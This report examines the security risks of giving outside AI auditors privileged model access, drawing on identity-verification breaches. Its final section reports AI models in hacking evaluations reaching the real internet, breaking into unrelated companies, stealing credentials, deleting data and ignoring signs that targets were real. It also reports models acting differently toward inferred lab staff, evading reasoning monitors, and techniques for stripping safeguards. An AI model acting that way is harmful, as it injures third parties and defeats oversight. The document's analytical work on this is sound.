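# Security, incentive and misuse risks when outside auditors get privileged access to AI models

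## What AI auditors are given access to, and why identity checks are a useful comparison

In an AI audit, an outside organisation (the auditor or evaluator) examines an AI model or the company that builds it (the developer). Auditors check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether the developer keeps its public safety promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the most capable systems as checks of a developer's claims and practices, based on deep, secure access to non-public information.

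Such audits require privileged access, meaning anything beyond what an ordinary customer gets. This can include unreleased models, models without their safeguards (the filters and monitoring that block misuse), internal test results, and conversations with staff. At the extreme, it includes the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone who copies them run it.

Identity-verification companies have worked under a similar arrangement for longer. A bank or website sends a customer to the company, the customer submits a photo of their passport and a scan of their face, and the company reports whether they are who they claim to be. AI auditors and identity-verification companies are both verifiers, meaning they examine something on behalf of others and vouch for it, and both need sensitive material to do so.

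### Who audits advanced AI

AI auditing is a small field. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do without human help and assesses whether developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for national security risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

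By late 2026 there were a few more. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation, and Goodfire, a company, studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

### Four kinds of access

The terms for different kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. One of its examples, sycophancy, can show what each kind of access lets an auditor do. A sycophantic model panders to its users, for instance by giving self-declared conservatives and self-declared liberals different answers to the same question.

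With black-box access, the auditor writes inputs and reads outputs. The obvious test is to ask the same questions under each political introduction and compare the answers. Different answers are evidence of sycophancy, but matching answers are only weak evidence against it, because the auditor may have asked the wrong questions.

Grey-box access also gives the auditor a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The auditor can then see whether the user's politics change the probability of an answer even when the answer stays the same. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor can use these probabilities to measure a tendency directly, whereas a black-box tester has to estimate it from many samples.

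An auditor with white-box access can see the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it works) and its gradients (which show how a small change in one number would alter the result), and can also retrain the model. The auditor can train a simple classifier on the activations and test whether it can tell the conservative from the liberal. If it can't, the model probably isn't carrying that information at all, and this test is better evidence of that than many transcripts would be.

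Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor worried about political bias could check who rated the answers the model learned from. METR had similar access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could not have checked Anthropic's reasoning this way by only querying the models.

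Researchers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning (further training on new examples) under white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert ask developers and evaluators to agree on shared terms in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, where an auditor can run any analysis on the model's internals but cannot copy the weights.

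### Why black-box testing falls short

Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot prove that a model has none. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors guess which ones matter. A developer who knows those guesses can train the model to pass the tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

Deeper access can reveal problems that ordinary testing misses. An auditor with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and no human tester would think of typing them. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed models of 2023, by developing them on open models first. Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety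 training, which suggests that the training had hidden the dangerous ability without removing it. Auditors who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had missed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit, works on any model, and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but later evidence undermines this. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average, but models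 gave more cautious answers to people they inferred were AI-lab employees. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning doesn't.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) extends the argument beyond the model to the company itself. It objects to testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before the public sees it, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Deeper access to a finished model does not help much with either problem, so auditors need to be there earlier and see how the company works.

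### Why auditors switch the safeguards off

A released model normally refuses dangerous requests, and separate filters screen its inputs and outputs. An auditor who asks for help making a pathogen and gets a refusal learns that the safeguards worked once, but not whether the model could provide that help without them. This matters because safeguards fail. Users find wordings that get around them, customers with fine-tuning access can remove them, and a thief with the weights can run the model without filters.

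Auditors ask for a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that teaches refusal, and for the filters to be turned off. Charnock and colleagues say this access helps set an upper bound on what the model can do and lets the auditor estimate how much protection the safeguards add.

Under these definitions, access to a helpful-only model counts as black-box, because the auditor still only types prompts and reads replies. The labels describe how much of a model's internals an auditor can see, which is a poor guide to how much harm the access could do. A stolen login to a helpful-only model is probably more useful to a criminal than a full view of the internals of a model that anyone can already download.

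### How much access auditors get in 2026

At the start of the year, most auditors still lacked privileged access to models. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators who had black-box access, little technical information, and only days for work that needed weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Brundage and colleagues, writing the same month as Charnock and colleagues, placed the best existing practice on the lowest of their four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out that the developer was deceiving it about something important only at the highest level, and they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible.

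Auditors then quickly gained deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee level" access too. That month, developers also signed a White House accord that included outside evaluation.

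METR's team at Anthropic had started by mid-October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the deal, describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, which may matter more than the tools. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily," and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

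OpenAI has been more sparing with access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and provides for a secure on-site environment. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company under what Apollo calls scoped rules of access (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's arrangement is smaller. It lasts six weeks from early December and covers a selection of internal evaluations and a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise,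 and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise called the pilot much more restrictive.

An auditor may also see much more than it can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say that redactions had occurred. Transluce cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. So the deeper the access, the more an outside reader has to take on the auditor's word. A bank that relies on an identity check is in a similar position, because it buys a yes-or-no result and doesn't examine the passport itself.

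### Three ways a verifier can fail

An identity-verification company can leak the passport images and face scans it holds, and an AI auditor could similarly leak notes on how to get round a model's filters or details of a developer's training methods. Charnock and colleagues also describe how an evaluator who works for several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

An outside company that is given access can misuse it. An employee of an identity company could look up a former partner, or the company could use face scans in ways customers never agreed to. Similarly, a malicious AI evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack.

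An AI auditor can wrongly call a dangerous model safe, just as an identity checker can accept a forged passport. Even an honest auditor can make this mistake, because a week may be too short to find the problem or because the auditor may come to like the developer's staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a developer's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

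Since verifiers serve many clients, one failure can spread. METR alone has assessed models from four competing developers this year.

Reducing one of these failures can also make the other worse. An identity company that demands more documents will catch more forgeries, but it will hold more data for a thief to steal. An auditor limited to a week of black-box queries has little to leak but will miss a lot. Restrictions that make an audit more secure can therefore make its verdict less reliable. This is easy to overlook because nobody sends out the equivalent of a breach notice when a verifier vouches for the wrong thing.

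### Where the comparison may break

A government can cancel a stolen passport and a developer can cancel a stolen login, but nobody can recall copied model weights. A thief who has them can run the model for as long as they like and pass it on. Identity checks can also expose something irreplaceable, because nobody can issue a person a new face. The embedded auditors of 2026 work on machines that the developer supplies, so they may never hold the weights themselves. We therefore need evidence on whether the access developers actually grant auditors lets anyone get a copy out.

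There are also few AI auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a specialist for every role on the development team, and such people are scarce. A bank can drop a careless identity-checking company and hire a rival, but an AI developer has perhaps half a dozen auditors to choose from, and each auditor has only a handful of possible clients. These small numbers could make each side slow to punish the other, but they could also make the auditors easier to vet.

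AI auditors have to guard against the system they are examining as well as against thieves, because a model, unlike a passport, can act during the check. It may adjust its behaviour to the examiner, and an agent may reach computers outside its test, as some did in 2026.

Unlike a customer opening a bank account, who has little say in how the identity check works, an AI developer largely decides what its auditor may see. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to correct this imbalance by asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.

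### Risks that verifiers create and risks that they bear

Leaks, misuse and false vouching by a verifier can harm developers, the people whose passports it holds and the public that relies on its word. Verifiers also face dangers themselves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and in May probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

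These harms call for different remedies. A confidentiality agreement protects the developer but doesn't help an auditor facing a lawsuit. But the harms are connected. Thieves who breach an auditor's security may steal a developer's secrets, and an auditor that could be ruined by a lawsuit or a hostile politician has a reason to soften its findings.

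## Leaks and abuse at identity-verification companies

Identity-verification companies have leaked licences, passports and face scans many times. Most of the leaks began with an ordinary security failure, such as a stolen password or a database with no password. Insiders and fake customers have also abused their access, and attackers have used verifiers' systems to issue false assurances, but fewer of these cases are documented.

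### Nexus and IDScan

On 31 August 2026 a source told the security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) about Nexus, a new criminal service on the dark web. Its operators were selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, along with over 10 million identity cards and at least 579,000 medical cards. They used Krebs's own licence as the free sample in their advertisement. A blank search returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, which fits the totals they claimed. The number of licences grew by nearly 400,000 in a day.

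The sellers said only that the images came from a major identity-verification company. To work out which one, Krebs asked more than a dozen friends and relatives if he could search for their licences. He found nine, all belonging to people who had been travelling on or very close to the date stamped on their scans. Krebs and his mother had handed their licences to the same Hertz car-rental clerk, and their scans were seconds apart. Zach Edwards, a security researcher, hadn't rented a car, but a cannabis dispensary in Las Vegas had scanned his licence. The dispensary's owner had an exclusive agreement with IDScan, a Louisiana company that also listed Hertz as a client and carries out more than 21 million checks a month.

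IDScan's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) confirmed that an intruder had access to part of its cloud from 4 April to 2 September. The company learned of this around 1 September, about five months after the access began. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that IDScan named the FBI among those who had alerted it, in a filing in Illinois. IDScan hasn't explained how the intruder got in, but Whittaker sees a possible clue in its statement that it has since restricted its APIs, the interfaces through which clients' software connects to its systems.

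The number of people affected by the theft is still unclear. IDScan's preliminary estimate in Illinois was 13 to 15 million, about a tenth of the number of licences on sale. Repeat scans of the same people could explain some of the gap. But IDScan did not say how it reached its estimate, and it said it had not seen the whole collection because full access required payment.

The length of the theft is also in dispute, since the sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year. Krebs's scan dated from June 2025, but that doesn't confirm their claim, because an intruder who arrived in April 2026 could have taken an old scan that IDScan still had. If the company's dates are right, it kept a copy of Krebs's licence for at least nine months after he picked up the car.

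Krebs's record also included infrared and ultraviolet images, which document readers use to check hidden security features. Experts warned him that forgers could use such images as a template for fake licences that pass automated checks. A leak from one verifier can therefore make fakes harder for all the others to detect. The closest equivalent for an AI auditor is probably a collection of prompts that get past one model's filters and might also work on other companies' models.

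IDScan offered free credit monitoring and said it was not aware of any misuse of the data, although criminals had been advertising it for sale. The company told search engines not to list its online notice, according to The Record's *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*. By 7 September, IDScan faced four proposed class actions (Abdullahi, 2026, *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach*).

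### IDMerit's disputed billion records

In February 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that its researchers had found an unencrypted database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. They linked it to IDMerit, which checks identities for banks and other businesses. Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database* puts the total at about one billion sensitive records from at least 26 countries, including names, home addresses and national identification numbers. *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records* (Bîzgă, 2026) reports that the researchers found the database on 11 November 2025 and told the company at once. There is no public confirmation that criminals copied the database.

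IDMerit denies leaking anything. It told Biometric Update that it stores no customer data and only connects clients to independent data sources. An ethical hacker had warned it that some of those sources might have left ports open. IDMerit found no problem in its own systems, and its partners told it that nobody had breached theirs. IDMerit says that when it asked for a report as proof, it received a demand for money, which it took as a sign of an attempted ransom. Cybernews says that it learned about the request for payment only after publishing and that its in-house team had confirmed the findings.

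These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both allow for an open database somewhere in the network that IDMerit relies on, and much of the disagreement is about who was responsible for it. A demand for payment reflects badly on whoever made it, but it is weak evidence about whether the database was open. The billion figure is best read as Cybernews's estimate of how many records outsiders could have reached, not how many were stolen.

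### Stolen passwords, support desks and test servers

AU10TIX, an Israeli company, has verified users for TikTok, Uber and X. In June 2024, 404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses* reported that a security researcher had found a set of the company's administrator credentials, which had been available online for more than a year. The credentials gave access to a logging platform, which engineers use to monitor their software, and the logs contained names, birth dates and links to images of identity documents. According to Malwarebytes' *Driving licences and other official documents leaked by authentication service* (2024), the credentials probably came from a manager's computer infected with an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords. AU10TIX said it no longer used the system and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.

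Sumsub, another verification company, reports in its *Security Incident Update* (2026) that an attacker gained access to an internal support environment in July 2024 by submitting a malicious attachment through an outside ticketing platform. Sumsub discovered this 18 months later, in January 2026. The data it knows to have been exposed was mostly names, with some email addresses and phone numbers, and it says the intruder did not reach any identity documents. Ndax, a cryptocurrency exchange and Sumsub client, says in its *Security Notice* that Sumsub detected the incident on 22 January and told customers on 2 February.

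Sumsub took 18 months to notice the intrusion, though it found no sign of the attacker in its systems after July 2024. The company has regular independent security audits, including assessments against ISO 27001, a widely used international standard, but such audits evidently don't guarantee that a company will spot an intruder quickly.

In February 2026, researchers found source maps, files that help a reader reconstruct the code behind a web page, on a test site belonging to Persona, whose clients include OpenAI and Roblox. Gioino (2026) reported that nearly 2,500 files were accessible and that they showed Persona comparing faces against watchlists. In *Post-incident review*, Persona's Neal Harris (2026) wrote that the company disabled the site within an hour of learning about the researchers' post and that the incident did not affect customer data. Persona later told the security firm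 Malwarebytes that the test site was isolated from its live systems (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

According to Persona, no passports leaked, but outsiders learned something about what the company checks. An AI auditor could do similar damage by exposing its test questions.

Identity documents belonging to users of Discord, a chat platform, leaked in 2025. Paganini (2026), in *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data*, reports that around 70,000 government IDs leaked through an outside support provider. Discord named the provider as 5CA, which denied that anyone had hacked its systems and said it had not handled government IDs for Discord. The documents came from users who had challenged a decision about their age. AdGuard's *First, but not the last?* explains that these users had to submit their ID or a selfie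 again.

The leak came from the appeals process, which AI audits also have. When a developer disputes a finding, someone has to send the transcripts back and forth, and they may use email or a shared document that is less carefully secured than the test itself.

### Bribed insiders and fake customers

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that must check its customers' identities, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy customer records the workers already had access to. The records covered nearly 70,000 people and included images of identity documents. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

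The support workers needed to open customer records to do their jobs, so stronger passwords would not have stopped them. An embedded AI auditor similarly needs privileged access to do the work. Auditors may be harder to bribe, because a developer can vet six researchers more closely than a large outsourced workforce. But an auditor with access to an unreleased model could be worth far more to a foreign intelligence service than a support worker is to a gang of fraudsters.

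Criminals can also gain access by pretending to be customers. ChoicePoint, an American data broker that sold background checks and identity verification, disclosed in 2005 that fraudsters had opened accounts by posing as legitimate businesses. The fraudsters obtained records on more than 163,000 people. The US Federal Trade Commission accused ChoicePoint of ignoring obvious warning signs in their applications, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $10 million in penalties and $5 million in compensation.

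A fake AI evaluator would find it harder to get privileged access today, because developers work with a handful of organisations whose staff they know. This protection would weaken if developers gave such access to hundreds of university groups and start-ups.

### DigiNotar and the forged certificates

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, failed in a different way when an attacker used it to vouch for false claims. A certificate authority is a company that confirms to web browsers that a site belongs to its supposed owner. If a browser trusts the authority, it accepts any certificate the authority signs.

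In the summer of 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the connections of people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that the certificate had been presented to about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them Iranian. DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. An Iranian user reported the problem in late August, after Google's Chrome browser rejected the certificate because DigiNotar was not on Chrome's built-in list of authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google.

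Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks. Many Dutch government websites depended on DigiNotar's certificates, so the government had to take over running the company while arranging replacements.

An exact repeat of the DigiNotar breach is unlikely in AI auditing, because no software automatically accepts an audit report and an auditor could publicly disown a forged one. A more plausible danger is that an intruder changes the test results before the auditor reads them, and the auditor then signs a false conclusion in good faith. The model being tested might also change the results if it could reach the files. Chrome caught the false certificate by checking it against information that DigiNotar didn't control, which is a reason to have a second team repeat the most important tests on separate machines. DigiNotar's collapse also suggests that a discredited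 AI auditor would be hard to replace, given how few there are.

### Eighty-eight known incidents

The largest published count of these incidents comes from a report, summarised by Paganini, by Mysterium VPN, a company that sells software for hiding internet users' locations. The report covers 88 documented incidents since 2011 in which someone breached, exposed or sold data collected to check people's identity or age. In 41 of them, the leaked data included identity documents, selfies, fingerprints or other biometric data. The company counts 2.15 billion records that the organisations confirmed or researchers verified, and separately lists another 4.54 billion that only attackers or sellers have claimed.

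Mysterium has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a VPN, and Dominykas Zukas, who writes for the company, advises readers worried about age checks to use one. Many of the incidents are easy to confirm elsewhere, but the company chose which to include. The list covers government registries as well as verification companies, so it doesn't show how one industry performed. It also includes IDMerit, and if that case's disputed billion counts as verified by researchers, it makes up nearly half of the 2.15 billion.

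We also can't use the list to calculate the risk per check or per company, because nobody knows how many checks all the world's verifiers have performed since 2011. IDScan alone performs around 250 million a year. Thirty-seven of the incidents happened between January 2024 and August 2026, about three and a half times the monthly rate of the previous 13 years. But the number of checks was also growing quickly, so the risk of any one check may have risen or fallen.

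The list also leaves out incidents that nobody had discovered. Sumsub's incident would not have been on it a year ago, and the list came out days before Krebs exposed Nexus. The proportion that leaked documents, 41 out of 88, may be too high because a leaked passport makes a better news story than a leaked list of names.

A stolen password, an open database and a bribed employee need different defences, so Mysterium's report seems to oversimplify when it describes the 88 incidents as one failure repeated. The count does show that such leaks are common enough for anyone designing an AI audit to plan for one.

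### Keeping everything, for everyone

Several causes recur across these cases, and the most basic is that verifiers keep documents after checking them. *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?*, an IDScan help page for customers, says that new accounts collect everything and keep it by default. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) reported that customers on the cheapest plan could not change how long IDScan kept records, though the help page now lists automatic deletion on every plan. The one exception to the default is images of US military IDs, which IDScan deletes automatically because federal law restricts copying them, so the company was evidently able to delete by default.

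Craig Keefner, an industry analyst, told Krebs that the whole sector treats a scan as a record to archive, when it needs only a yes-or-no answer. Keefner's firm reviewed 26 vendors and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) notes that clients often have to pay extra to stop a verifier from storing scans. However, laws can require businesses to retain identifying information, according to Gizmodo's *Identity Verification Is Broken*.

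Keefner argues that a kiosk that keeps no data can't become the source of a 153-million-record sale. This is right if the kiosk checks the document itself. If it sends the scan to a central server, an intruder there can copy each scan as it arrives, so deletion limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. At IDScan's rate of 21 million checks a month, an intruder would collect over 100 million scans in five months.

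AI auditors will also be tempted to keep old transcripts and prompts that defeated a model's filters, because these are useful for the next audit and for research. Auditors have a better reason to keep records than a car-rental desk that checks IDs. An identity check confirms facts that a government has already recorded, and Gizmodo describes cryptographic methods that let someone prove they are over 21 without revealing their name or address. Nobody has a record of whether a new model can help build a weapon, so an auditor has to investigate and then defend its conclusion. If it has deleted the evidence, it can't answer a developer who disputes the finding. Storing the evidence on the developer's machines would reduce the risk of theft from the auditor, but it would also give the developer control of it.

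A breach does more damage when a verifier stores many clients' data together. IDScan, which by Keefner's count had about 120 staff worldwide, served roughly 4,000 customers, so a single intrusion exposed people who had rented cars as well as people who had bought cannabis. A client's data may still be at risk after it stops using a verifier. Caesars Entertainment told Krebs that it had not used IDScan's system since February 2025 and had not authorised IDScan to keep its data, yet IDScan still listed it as a client. IDScan told Caesars that the incident should not affect it.

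A thief who broke into an AI auditor's files might likewise find several competing developers' secrets in one place. Embedding auditors at each developer should make this less likely. If METR's researchers examine Anthropic's models on Anthropic's laptops and OpenAI's models on OpenAI's, the two companies' secrets are together only in the researchers' memories.

### Stolen logins and weak suppliers

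The AU10TIX leak apparently began with one infected computer, and malware could steal an AI auditor's login in the same way. AU10TIX's clients could not easily have seen who was reading the company's logs, but an AI developer runs the model on its own servers, so it can monitor an auditor's account and cancel it.

However, this protection is weaker for dangerous-capability tests. Auditors running these tests ask the model for help with pathogens and cyberattacks, so a thief's questions could look like ordinary testing. Developers would have to watch for other signs, such as an unfamiliar location or a sudden change in the number of queries. Auditors who want to keep their methods secret from the developer may also object to close monitoring, but they would lose some of this protection without it.

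Several companies blamed third parties. Discord blamed its support contractor, IDMerit pointed to independent data sources, and Sumsub (2025) said a contractor for one of its customers, Merkur AG, had exposed the customer's access credentials. The companies had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but their claims are plausible because every supplier with access gives attackers another way in.

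Schneier (2026) makes a related point in *One Million Passports Leaked Online*, about a system that checked the ages of cannabis customers and leaked almost a million passports. The passports could get people across borders, but the system's security was only suited to selling cannabis. An AI auditor makes the same mistake if it tests a helpful-only model from a well-protected machine and then pastes the answers into an ordinary spreadsheet for an outside biologist to grade. Developers can prevent some of this by supplying the machines, but only if they also supply the tools and experts the auditor needs.

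### Slow discovery and who bears the cost

IDScan took about five months to learn of its breach, and Sumsub took 18 months. AU10TIX's credentials were online for over a year. Sumsub found its breach itself, but outsiders discovered the problems at the other two companies. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a copy can be taken without the owner noticing. These cases suggest that a lack of known leaks from AI auditors is weak evidence that there have been none, particularly for an organisation that has existed for only a few years.

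Theft may be easier to detect in AI audits than at identity-verification companies when someone steals access to a model, because using that access leaves traces on the developer's servers, but this doesn't help with stolen documents. If someone copied an auditor's unredacted report on a developer's training methods, the first sign might be a competitor's unexpected progress, and even then the developer couldn't be sure of the cause.

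Hertz or a dispensary, rather than the people whose licences leaked, chose IDScan. Keefner told Krebs that consumers have no way to find out which vendor processed their scan. A business choosing a verifier wants a fast, cheap check, and most of the harm from a leak falls on others, so IDScan's customers had little reason to pay more for a plan that stored less data.

AI developers have a stronger incentive to choose carefully, because a leak by an auditor would expose their own trade secrets. But developers would not bear all the harm. If a criminal used a stolen login to a helpful-only model to plan a biological attack, the victims would be the public, who had no say in how the developer chose the auditor or protected its access. A developer acting in its own interest would therefore guard its training methods closely but might spend too little on preventing misuse of the model.

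## Incidents at AI contractors and outside evaluators

AI developers have shared sensitive material with outsiders for only a few years, so the record of incidents is shorter than for identity-verification companies. Researchers and contractors have leaked model weights, access and documents. But in the worst incidents at AI auditors, models being tested in 2026 broke into the systems of unrelated companies, often without anyone noticing for months.

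### Weights, documents and logins

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could then download the models. Meta asked websites to remove copies but couldn't get them all taken down. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company to ask how it had weighed the risks.

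Meta reviewed applications before granting access, but it gave every successful applicant a full copy, so one leak was enough to make the weights public. An audit team is much smaller, which makes a leak less likely, but if its members hold copies of the weights, a single careless or dishonest member can still leak them. The case is weaker evidence about how much harm a leak would cause, because LLaMA was not very capable by 2026 standards and Meta let the public download its successor a few months later.

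Documents can leak through a simple mistake. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, a contractor that hires people to write and rate training data, had left files about its work for Anthropic in an open online folder. The files included lists of websites that workers could and could not use. An auditor with outside-the-box access may hold more sensitive documents and could expose them the same way.

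In April 2026 outsiders apparently gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its skill at hacking. Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord group had been using it regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web, so the access was probably real. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments.

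It is less clear how the group got in. The Next Web reports that they guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. Fortune (2026) reports that one member's job at an outside contractor helped. Both accounts could be true, since someone who guesses the address may still need a working login. Either way, the group could use the model but didn't have a copy of it, so Anthropic could cut off their access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

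None of the outsiders in these cases was an AI auditor. This is only mildly reassuring, because there are few auditors and most have had deep access for less than a year.

### Irregular's open connection

The company Irregular uses capture-the-flag exercises to test models' hacking skills for several leading developers. It builds a simulated network, hides secret information (the flag) on one machine, and instructs a model to break in and fetch it. The attack is harmless as long as the simulation is sealed.

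In some of these tests, the model could also reach the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection, which neither company knew about, to a misunderstanding between the two. Anthropic's prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not list the systems it could attack. The models kept their safety training but ran without the usual safeguards.

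On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found six runs in which Claude broke into real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

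In August, while collecting material for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, from runs with internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, but found nothing else as severe. An evaluator with a few dozen staff couldn't run a search on this scale, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could either.

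About seven months passed between the January incident and its discovery, longer than IDScan took to learn of its intruder. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In four runs, Claude attacked the same company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

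Anthropic at first considered this more an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise, but it later retreated from that view. Its researchers restarted the run involving the malicious package from various points and added stronger signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5, the model in that run, kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own in the original incident but continued in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

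Correcting the false prompt may not be enough, because a model that discounts signs that its targets are real may go on attacking them. The evaluator therefore has to close the network. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended.

Better monitoring would have helped. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the attacks. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

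### One evaluator, four developers

On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real web domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site.

Meta confirmed its own case the next day. It said an error by Irregular had given one of its models unintended internet access (Reuters, 2026). Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, made changes to the victim's internal systems.

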